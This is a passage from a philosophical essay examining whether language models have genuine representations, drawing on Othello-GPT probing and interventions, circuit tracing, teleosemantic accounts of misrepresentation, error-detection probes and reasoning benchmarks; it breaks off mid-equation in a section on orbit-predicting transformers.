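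Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding vectors to the model's activations. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a vector for that square at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

The failed linear probes illustrate Yetman's warning that an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that information is absent. The interventions also help determine what the states are about. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so the information in the states fits both descriptions equally well. But the model's later layers treat a disc according to whose it is, which favours "mine".

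Researchers have also identified some of the parts of the model that use the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the board accurately predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. Some units respond when a particular diagonal makes a square legal. When the researchers switched off the units for one pattern, the probability of the square it can make legal sometimes fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the centre of the board, this happened in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the square legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. In most cases the probability did not fall that far, so the model must have other ways of finding the move.

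The model probably has one way of predicting legal moves that uses less of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game almost every empty square is a legal move, so a rough rule would often be enough to predict them. Even so, changing the model's internal board state in 1,000 late positions changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

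The main result has held up in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board can be read linearly even from a one-layer transformer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several kinds of language model. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the interventions in transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. Vectors from a probe for the classic game could edit boards in a variant about as well as vectors from the variant's own probe.

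*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a model of taxi routes. The taxi was one move from its goal. The researchers subtracted the vector for its intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the goal but in a different direction. In 93.0% of 200 test cases, the model chose the move that was right for the new intersection. It did so in 8.0% of cases when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections instead, and never when they made no edit.

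### How widely the model uses the board

These experiments concern move prediction, and a model might use the board only for that. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this by giving Othello models small sets of examples from new tasks, with randomly generated answers, and checking whether the models extended the answers in a way that was consistent with the board. The models did this poorly, even though nearly 100% of their moves were legal.

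This is a weakness by Yetman's standard that a representation should help explain behaviour in many tasks. The model may still use the board when it predicts moves, since Wu's second mark doesn't require a state to serve several purposes. But a state that serves only one purpose can have indefinite content, as in the signalling game, where "state 1 obtains" and "perform act 1" translated the signal equally well. The content is more definite in the Othello model, because one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the discs around it. "This disc is mine" explains all these effects, while no single instruction about where to move does.

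*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly argues that the Othello interventions support a board representation with a role in prediction, and that calling this a world model doesn't justify any broader claim about understanding. It discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows that language models build world models, which he connected to a qualified form of understanding.

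For some other states of the same model, the evidence so far shows only that they carry information, not that the model uses it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify which of three rules an illegal move broke. This might matter for whether the model can register a mistake, but they leave causal tests to future work.

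### Interventions in full-scale models

A language model trained on ordinary text has no board that researchers can check its states against. One approach is to train a second network to break the activations down into simpler features, then see which texts activate each feature. In a 2024 study that Yetman describes, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its usual value, the model's answers mentioned the bridge where they otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified the model as the bridge. Holding a feature for brain sciences high changed the model's answer about the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

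Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four conditions. The changes fit the features' apparent contents, but they are rather crude. A state that only made words about the bridge more likely would have much the same effect, and we may learn little about what a feature does at ordinary values from setting it to ten times its usual value. The Othello interventions are better evidence because changing one disc had specific consequences for other squares.

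Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, comes closer to that standard. The researchers built a replacement model, a more interpretable network that imitates parts of the original, and used it to trace which features influence which others on a given prompt. In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the trace, it appeared that "Dallas" activated features for Texas and that these helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

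The model seems to use the state's identity to find its capital. If the Texas features only made Texan words more likely, there would be no reason for the substitution to produce California's capital in particular. But the trace also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like a memorised association, so the model was relying on both. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A successful intervention on one prompt is therefore good evidence about that prompt, but much weaker evidence about how the model works in general.

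*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research of this kind, notes that researchers in the 1990s were already extracting the workings of small recurrent networks and writing them down as simple machines with a finite number of states. The survey also reports calls for the field to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

### Memorisation and look-up tables

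The main rival explanation is that language models store patterns from their training text and retrieve them. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of retrieval, an imaginary machine now known as Blockhead that contains a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. It finds the conversation so far in the list and gives the next line. It would reply as well as a person does without working out what to say.

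No language model could literally be a Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, a list of them would need about 10⁸² entries, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner add that language models can memorise only a limited amount of text and that they produce text that was not in their training data, although they do memorise some passages word for word.

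A less extreme sceptic could say that models store a smaller table and combine its entries. Yetman replies that tables can't handle new cases. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12, but the Othello model handled an opening that wasn't in its training data. Yetman infers that many of the boards were also new to the model. This goes slightly too far, because Li and colleagues note that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The sequences were still new, which is enough to rule out a table of sequences.

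Yetman's other example is a study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model 60 examples of colour names paired with numerical codes. The model then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired names and codes at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each name had an unfamiliar code but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

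A sceptic can replace the table with a fuzzy one, which gives similar inputs the same output. Yetman describes a fuzzy table that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. It stores *chaton* as the translation of "kitten", and also gives *chaton* for "kitty" because the two words share the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman argues that this is not an alternative to representation, because the table compares inputs with stored representations of letter pairs.

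That reply weakens the conclusion. The same table would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, since "kitchen" shares "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten". If this counts as using representations, showing that a model does more than exact look-up is very weak evidence that it uses anything about kittens. Yetman replies similarly to the idea that a language model is a compressed copy of its training text, arguing that compression may be how representations form. But Wu already allows that a learned state can compress regularities in text and still be a statistical encoding.

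The Othello interventions are a stronger argument against a lookup table than the model's success with new games is. In a table of move sequences, no entry stands for a single disc, so updating the predictions to reflect a change in one disc's colour would mean editing the entries for each sequence separately. Nanda and colleagues used the same vectors after many different games, and the model's predictions changed to suit each board.

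Yetman also accepts that behaviour alone can't show how a system works. A driver might reach her children's school by a new route because she has a map, or because she always turns right. Researchers can still design behavioural tests that make some explanations much less likely, then use interventions to look for an internal map.

### Form and content

The hardest objection applies to any computing system. A computer's circuits respond to voltages and a neuron responds to the chemicals that reach it, not to what the signals are about. In 1980 Jerry Fodor generalized this as the formality condition, which holds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, roughly their shape, and not to their meaning or truth. Adding a vector to a language model's activations also changes their form, and the later layers respond to the new numbers. A critic could conclude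 that even the Othello model isn't sensitive to the content of its states.

On that strict reading, however, brains would fail the test too. So would the symbols of the language of thought, which Wu explicitly intends the three marks to cover. The second mark must therefore allow a process to be sensitive to content by responding to form.

One way to understand the use of content is to ask whether changes in a state's form have effects that fit its content. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao's requirement that the behaviour change "in *intelligible* ways relating to the putative content" of the representation. The Othello model meets this requirement, because changing its representation of one disc alters its predictions for just those moves whose legality depends on that disc. Another way is to ask why the system responds to the form, a question about what Dretske calls structuring causes.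 Training connected the Othello model's later layers as it did because the discs on the board determined which moves could come next.

The system's operations must also be able to respond to the form, as with the structural correspondences that Williams discusses. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, points out that attention lets a transformer use relations between its states. Attention multiplies the vectors for different tokens together, so the similarity between two states can affect what happens next. Many older networks compressed everything they had read into one vector and had no operation that compared the states of separate words. Such a network could not use the similarities between words even if it contained the same ones as a transformer.

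So the mark can be met, but Wu's contrast between content and distributional position is still unclear. A word embedding passes similar tests. If researchers moved the embedding for "Tuesday" to where "Thursday" is, the model's predictions would change to suit Thursday, yet training placed both embeddings according to the words around them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) calls language models anti-representationalist because they derive their vectors only from contexts within language. But the Othello model also learned only from sequences of moves, and where a state came from doesn't determine what the model later uses it for.

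Researchers can tell whether a model tracks the board or the distributional position only in cases where the two lead to different predictions. The distributional position of an unfinished game can be defined as the set of continuations that follow it in the training data, with their frequencies. In games of random legal moves, this depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Two games that reach the same board by different routes, with the same player to move, therefore have the same possible continuations. A model that tracked distributional position perfectly would treat them alike, as would a model that tracked the board, so researchers can't use ordinary test games to determine which one a model tracks.

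Unreachable boards can help show whether the model uses the content of a state or only its distributional position. No game leads to these boards, so they have no continuations in the training data and no distributional position in this sense, yet the model predicted the moves that would be legal on them. A sceptic might reply that each disc had a familiar effect and the model simply combined these effects. But one would expect a system that uses the board to get the legal moves on a new board in this way. The sceptic's description then differs from the other only in not saying that the model's states are about the board.

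Expert players may continue the same position differently depending on how they reached it. Li and colleagues trained a second model on a much smaller collection of championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a championship-trained model, unlike the model trained on random games, didn't treat the same board as the same state. It would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

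Some of that difference could arise because the championship model had fewer games to learn from. Relying less on the board could also be a reasonable way to predict experts' moves, since their habits carry information that the board leaves out. Still, two models with the same architecture, both trained to predict the next move, used the board to very different degrees. Ordinary text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because what people write next depends on their habits as well as on the facts.

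Circuit tracing provides some evidence that full-scale models can use more than the word patterns of one language. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. "Small" and *petit* appear among different words, so their shared features can't depend only on which words are nearby. But the two words have similar places within their own languages, and translations link them directly, so a model could have matched their patterns of use without using anything about size.

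## Whether a model can misrepresent by its own standard

A wrong answer from a language model doesn't show that any state inside the model was wrong. Wu's third mark requires that a state can misrepresent, and that misrepresenting is a failure for the system itself. A model can therefore meet this requirement only if it has its own standard of correctness.

### The frog and the bee

A frog has a neural state that usually occurs when a fly goes past. Sometimes a bee sets it off, and the frog snaps at that too. Millière and Buckner explain why a simple causal theory can't support the description that seems natural, that the state represents a fly and the frog was wrong about the bee. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "fly or bee", and the frog was right both times. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and another of his examples is a horse that looks like a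 dog in bad light. The frog's use of the state doesn't settle what it represents either, because the frog snaps at bees and flies alike.

Teleosemanticists ask why frogs have the state. Natural selection preserved the link between eye and tongue because it helped the frog's ancestors eat flies, even though it also made them snap at bees, which hurt them. The state's function is therefore to detect flies, and it fails when a bee sets it off.

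This lets teleosemanticists agree on the frog's whole history and still disagree about which cases are errors, since the flies that fed its ancestors were also small, dark, moving things. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a state can be incorrect because something went wrong in producing it, or because the system worked normally in an unfavorable environment. The frog's eye is working normally when it responds to the bee. According to Harding, teleosemanticists who follow Karen Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentation. They could say that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving things, so it was correct about the bee.

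Yetman, who doesn't make the possibility of error a condition for representation, adds that knowledge can't be false and yet is surely representational. But someone who knows that it's raining is in a state that would have been false if the rain had just stopped. We would then no longer call the state knowledge, but it would still be a representation.

### Three standards for one false answer

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is false, since Obama was born in Honolulu. Whether the model failed by its own standard depends on what that standard is.

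One candidate for the standard is the next-token loss. Suppose the training text gives Obama's birthplace as "Honolulu" nine times in ten and as "Chicago" once. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is higher, at 0.47. By this standard, a model that writes "Chicago" one time in ten is doing exactly what it should. The loss also compares the model's probabilities with a word that somebody has already written. When a chatbot answers a user, there is no such word, so the loss doesn't classify the answer as right or wrong.

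Another candidate is the norms of posttraining. By those norms, answering "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace is an error if human raters looked it up and marked the answer down, but not if they, like the model, associated him with Chicago and marked it up.

The designers' intentions are a third possible standard. If the designers wanted accurate answers, "Chicago" is an error by that standard, whatever the raters thought. It is still acceptable by the standard of next-token prediction, but acceptable by the raters' standard only if the raters were careless.

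Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may determine the functions of some artificial systems, but these intentions are the weakest candidate for the model's own standard. A company that wanted a quiz-show character who gets things wrong would count "Chicago" as a success, even if its network were identical to an ordinary chatbot's. An intention that never affected the training looks much like the observer's judgement that Wu excludes, and the loss or the raters' scores already reflect any intention that did.

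The two training standards may apply to different states of the same model, depending on which stage of training preserved each state. Harding also notes that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt gives states functions, and that there is selection among whole models too, since less successful ones soon become obsolete. Harding avoids these problems by stipulating the task in advance. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to explain a model's performance on that task, but it makes the standard the researcher's rather than the model's own.

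The disjunction problem also returns in posttraining, since a state's function could be to track the raters' opinions rather than the facts. This function fits the training history better, because the raters' opinions explain why training rewarded false answers as well as true ones. If so, a model that answers "Chicago" may not be misrepresenting anything when the raters share the mistake.

### A plural verb for a singular subject

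Misrepresentation is easier to look for in grammar, because the three standards mostly agree on what is grammatical. Most writers make their verbs match their subjects, and raters and designers generally want the same.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early study of whether models keep track of simple situations with a handful of objects. Its probes recovered the complete state of the situation in at most 53.8% of cases. The study left open whether a model's wrong predictions come from errors in its internal state. Millière and Buckner's test addresses that question for grammatical number.

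Suppose a model is given "The key to the cabinets" and assigns a probability of 0.8 to "are" and 0.2 to "is". The subject, "key", is singular, so the model favours the wrong verb. Researchers apply a probe already trained to detect the subject's grammatical number, and it outputs PLURAL. They then shift the activations until the probe outputs SINGULAR, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. If the probability of "is" rises to 0.9, the loss for that word falls from 1.61 to 0.11. Millière and Buckner would count this kind of result as evidence of misrepresentation.

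The test could have come out differently. If the probe had read SINGULAR from the start, the error would probably have come from how later layers used the state. If it had read PLURAL but correcting the state had made no difference, something other than that state would have produced the verb.

Even the favourable result has rival explanations. The shift might have made the word "is" more likely without changing anything about the subject. Researchers could test this by checking whether the shift also makes "itself" more likely than "themselves" later in the sentence. Alternatively, the model might have had the number of both nouns right but treated "cabinets" as the subject, which would be an error about sentence structure rather than number. The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart if the same activations carry information about both.

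More careful experiments can deal with these rivals, but not with the disjunction problem. Someone could say that the state represents "a plural subject, or a singular subject with a plural noun after it". On this reading, the state was accurate and the later layers produced the wrong verb from it. The probe readings and the effects of the intervention would be the same either way. A theory of selected functions can decide between the two readings. Training preserved the state because it improved verb prediction after plural subjects, even though it made predictions worse in cases like "The key to the cabinets". The state's function is therefore to track plural subjects, which it failed to do in this case.

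This is why the test needs a theory to supply the standard. Millière and Buckner cite David Chalmers's point that the possibility of error is more a condition that any good theory of content must satisfy than a rule for determining a state's content.

Nobody can therefore find the standard by inspecting the network alone. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being created when lightning strikes a swamp. The equivalent here would be a network whose random initial weights happened to match those of a trained model. It would favour "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and the correction would work just as well. But nothing would have preserved its states for any purpose, so on classical teleosemantics it would have made no error. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's requirement that the failure belong to the system's "own organization", if that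 means how the system is arranged now. A teleosemanticist can reply that the history counts as the system's own because it explains why the parts are connected as they are.

### Signs of error inside the model

On the strong reading of the third mark, the system itself must register its failures. To test a model for this, researchers should look for an internal state that occurs when an answer is wrong and then check whether the model uses that state.

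Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for such states in four models on ten sets of questions and other tasks. They let the models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark from the activations. They probed the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the prompt or response. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

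| Method | Trivia | Pronouns and gender stereotypes | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The activations clearly contain information about errors, but the model uses it poorly when asked. In some cases the probe could pick out the correct answer to a question the model frequently got wrong. But its advantage over simpler methods was not always large. For Llama 3 on trivia questions, the probe scored 0.83, while the simpler method of using the lowest token score reached 0.79.

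These probes don't show that the model registers its own failures. The researchers supplied the correctness labels, so the probes learned the researchers' standard, and the experiment doesn't show that the model's later layers respond to the same information. The probes also carried over between tasks only when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, whereas a general signal of error should carry over between other tasks too.

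Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes, which sometimes did worse than guessing on negated statements, raise a similar doubt. Millière and Buckner suggest that such probes may have picked up a property like being a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia. That could produce scores below chance. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" reverses its truth value, so a signal of truth must change too, but a signal that only reflects how familiar the facts are may stay the same. If a probe relies on a signal that doesn't change at all and is right about 90% of the original statements, it is right about only 10% of their negations.

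Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation of what many of these signals reflect. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts about facts from the database Wikidata, and it completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Their example of an associated error is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, because the model draws on the same link between Obama and the city when it correctly says that he studied there. If it invents a birthplace for somebody it has no information about, the error is unassociated.

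On the same scale as in the table, existing detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. The researchers then trained the model to decline to answer when it would make one kind of error, while keeping its correct answers. It learned to decline in 82% of unassociated cases and 33% of associated ones. They conclude that the internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true.

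The sorting method guarantees some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. But the same similarity appeared when they disturbed the activations for the subject's name and for the last token, which they hadn't used for sorting. Associated errors are also fairly common on the subjects people are likely to ask about. For the most popular subjects, these errors made up 14% of all answers and about three in ten errors. Both models in the study are small by current standards and more than two years old, so larger models may have better signals.

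There is better evidence that models use a signal for unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to find directions in the activations that distinguish athletes, films and other entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing the activations along these directions changed whether a chatbot declined to answer. The directions came from the base model, so posttraining seems to have given an existing mechanism a new use. The signal is therefore arguably a state about the model itself that the model uses. But it occurs before the model has said anything, so it registers a lack of knowledge rather than a mistake. It also wouldn't help with "Chicago", since Obama is familiar.

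Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, report two kinds of signal, one that depends on the flow of information from question to answer and another that comes from the generated answer alone. The second could in principle let a model check what it has just written, although it might only reflect how typical the answer looks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines errors that models make with high confidence on financial questions that need several steps of calculation. It warns that reported progress in detecting errors depends heavily on how researchers build their benchmarks.

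### Frogs, infants and networks that have stopped learning

A model would register a failure in a fairly full sense if a state occurred because an earlier state had failed in its function, and if the new state made the model correct itself. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes write that a previous step was wrong and try again. This alone doesn't show that they registered a failure. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logic of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Researchers would need to find the signal behind the written correction, suppress it, and see whether the model still corrected itself.

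A frog would probably fail an equally strict test. If it snaps and swallows nothing, it may do something else next, as in Bickhard's account of errors that a system can detect for itself. But its mouth is empty whether there was no fly or the fly got away, so the frog registers that the action failed without locating the fault in what it saw. An infant who looks longer when a toy seems to pass through a wall does better, since her response depends on a mismatch between what she expected and what she saw. But longer looking doesn't show whether she treats her expectation as mistaken or the event as strange.

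If the strong reading excludes frogs, it conflicts with Wu's own account of what content-manipulable representation covers. Wu includes the biological representations of teleosemantics, of which the frog's response to flies is a standard example, and perceptual representations as Burge understands them. It would be odd if animals had to monitor their own mistakes to perceive anything. Wu could weaken the demand so that a failure only has to change what the system does next, which would let frogs pass but might also let quite simple machines pass.

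The strong reading also makes the answer depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. During pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the weights after every bad prediction. If the algorithm is part of the system, the system registers each of these failures and changes because of it. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and errors made in use do not change them. The same state for plural subjects would then satisfy the strong reading during pretraining and fail it afterwards, although it carried the same information and produced the same verbs.

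The weak reading avoids this result, because a state keeps its function when learning stops, just as the frog's state would if the frog could no longer learn. On that reading, the state for plural subjects is a good candidate for the third mark, if selected functions can supply a standard at all. Someone who holds the strong reading can still deny that language models have been shown to meet it, but would have to deny the same of frogs and perhaps of young infants.

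## Tests in which meaning and word statistics point to different answers

In addition to probes and interventions, which examine a model's internals, Wu proposes testing its behaviour on tasks where the content calls for one answer and the statistics of text favour another. An old riddle asks which is heavier, a pound of lead or a pound of feathers. Changing it to two pounds of feathers makes the feathers heavier, but texts that begin this way usually go on to say that the two weigh the same. A system that uses what the words are about should get the altered riddle right, while one that follows the usual wording should get it wrong.

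### Why failing the test is not conclusive

Wu expects a system with content-manipulable representations to perform structure-preserving operations that track content "even when distributional statistics and content come apart". An example of such an operation is inferring from "Ann is taller than Bob" that Bob is shorter than Ann.

Wu calls this an expectation rather than a necessary condition because the argument doesn't need a "strong biconditional". This reason is slightly odd, since a necessary condition is only half of a biconditional. A better reason is that Wu's definitions treat inference and composition as symptoms, and a system can have a condition without showing every symptom. For example, a small child may remember where she left her shoes and still insist that lead is heavier than feathers, no matter how many pounds of each there are.

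Millière and Buckner use a related distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A system can have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason, such as a confusing instruction. It can also succeed without the ability if the answers were in its training data or a shallow pattern happens to correlate with them. When a model solves a problem but fails after a trivial change to it, they take this as a sign that the first success didn't reflect competence.

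### The studies behind Wu's suspicion

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LogicAsker*, tested whether models had mastered the basic rules of formal logic. They started with 34 rules, expanded them to 208 by adding quantifiers such as "for all", and wrote a program that turned the rules into yes-or-no questions about random people and activities. Suppose that everyone either won't play squash or will go running, and that at least one person will play squash or tennis. It doesn't follow that anyone will go running, because that person may play only tennis. GPT-4 answered 60% of questions of this form correctly.

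The researchers tested six models on 5,200 questions. Overall accuracy ranged from 78% for ChatGPT to 98% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score is about as high as one could expect, since two people who checked 520 of the questions found that 3.5% were ungrammatical or ambiguous. The researchers then wrote new questions for the ten rules on which each model had done worst, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 71%. The failure rates in the paper's abstract, 29% to 90%, come from this second round, so they apply only to each model's ten weakest rules.

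Wu says the study shows that models follow corpus statistics instead of logical structure. But Wan and colleagues measured accuracy for each rule, and they varied the vocabulary and averaged the results to reduce the influence of associations between words. They didn't measure how often anything occurs in a corpus. A model that gets one rule wrong whatever the words are has a gap in its logic, but this design can't show whether corpus statistics caused it.

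One of their examples fits Wu's description better. The premises were that if Linda is sad then it is sunny, and that if it is sunny then Linda is sad. Asked whether it follows that the sky isn't overcast, GPT-4 correctly answered no. When the researchers told it to think step by step, the model wrongly inferred from the premises that the weather was sunny, added that sunny weather rules out an overcast sky, and answered yes. They conclude that the model fell back on common sense.

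Yet this is a strange example of a failure to track content. The first step is an ordinary logical mistake, but the second uses a truth about the weather. Such truths are irrelevant in formal logic, because an argument's validity depends on its form and not on its subject. A system that used what "sunny" is about would, if anything, be more likely to give the wrong answer than one that didn't. A defender of Wu could say that "if" and "or" have meanings too, and that a reasoner who followed them would get validity right. That is fair, but the test then concerns the contents of a few logical words, and gives little evidence about whether the model represents weather or squash.

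The study also contains a result that favours Wu's view, though Wu doesn't mention it. When Wan and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on about 5,200 similar questions, its accuracy on their test rose from 78% to 99.5%. On LogiQA, a separate set of 651 reading problems that require logic, it rose from 40.6% to 41.0%, or three more correct answers. ChatGPT seems to have learned the templates and very little that it could use elsewhere, although Wan and colleagues take the LogiQA gain as a sign that the training generalises.

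Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Unbiased Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to remove helpful associations by hiding the specific nouns. GPT-4 rewrote "Would students at Marist have to petition to get a rowing team?" as a question about School X and Sports Team Y. The model being tested then had to write a short program that would answer the question for any school and team. The researchers ran the program with the real names filled in, and it could query the same model for facts. They compared the results with the model's ordinary step-by-step answers to the original questions.

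| Model | Original question | Program for the abstract question | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9% | 63.4% | 89% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.6% | 59.7% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.0% | 46.1% | 73% |

Wu cites this as a decline that occurs even though the logical structure is unchanged. But the researchers changed two things at once, removing the nouns and requiring the models to write a program. The ranking in the table follows how often the programs ran. Mixtral's accuracy on one set of common-sense questions fell from 67.9% to 10.7%, far below chance. The correct answer in that set was always yes, while the sample programs that Zhou and colleagues print return "no" if no earlier step settles the question. Part of the decline may therefore come from how models write programs. A better comparison would have the models write programs for the original questions too.

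Zhou and colleagues also improved the results without changing the models. They had each model make up similar questions about familiar things, answer them, and keep the programs that agreed with those answers. This, together with a step in which the models revised their programs, added about 11 percentage points for both Llama and Mixtral. The models could apparently write better programs than the ones they first used.

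GPT-3.5 repeatedly gave wrong answers to a question about prime numbers in a sport, apparently because "prime number" led it to focus on mathematics rather than the scoring system. It wrote a correct program once the nouns naming the sport and the kind of number were hidden. This is the sort of interference from word associations that Wu has in mind, although it's a single example.

The third study, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023), explored an early version of GPT-4. In Wu's summary, the model did well where regularities in text point to the right answer and poorly where they don't. One test used sums of the form a × b + c × d. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it was right 58% of the time with single-digit numbers and 12% of the time with numbers from 20 to 39. This fits Wu's summary, because sums with larger numbers are rarer in text. But when Bubeck and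 colleagues asked it to write out the steps, it was right every time with numbers up to 40. The model had a method, and its earlier failures came from having no room to carry it out.

The newest model in these studies, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, so even flawless results could not establish how the systems of 2026 behave.

### People make the same kind of mistake

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. If it were valid, we could replace "roses" with "cows" and prove that cows are flowers.

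Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured this effect in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Their participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the rates were 71% and 10%, so participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

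In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported similar effects in several language models, which reasoned better when logic and common belief agreed.

Nobody concludes from the human results that people lack content-manipulable representations. People do badly on these arguments partly because they know what roses and flowers are. The same pattern in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks such representations, unless its errors differ from ours in some other way. One such difference would be errors that follow the wording of a familiar text rather than a belief about the world. The altered riddle is a better test for this than a syllogism, because nobody who considers what the words mean believes that two pounds of feathers weigh the same as one pound of lead.

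### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The strongest negative result comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned from. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

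They then tested whether it had learned the law behind the orbits. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. A much simpler method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

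One could object that the test was unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the model couldn't work out that mass from the positions. In the simulations, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. The researchers partly dealt with this by giving the model two true force values from each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits depend on both masses. The formula that best fit that model's predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

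It is less clear what the failure shows about representation. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. He was thinking about planets when he predicted their orbits, even though he had no law of gravitation. A model that predicts orbits without representing Newton's law could likewise have states that represent a planet's path. The negative result is evidence that the model doesn't represent Newton's law, but a stronger claim would need evidence that it also had nothing like Kepler's ellipses.

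Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both. They first found a likely cause of the original model's trouble. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe accounted for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A model with such a rough map would have trouble calculating the distances needed for Newton's law, although it might store a better map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

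They then trained transformers of their own on exact coordinates, with some random noise added, and varied how many past positions the model could see. Newton's laws need only two. If a planet is at position xₜ now and was at xₜ₋₁ a short time Δt ago, its next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

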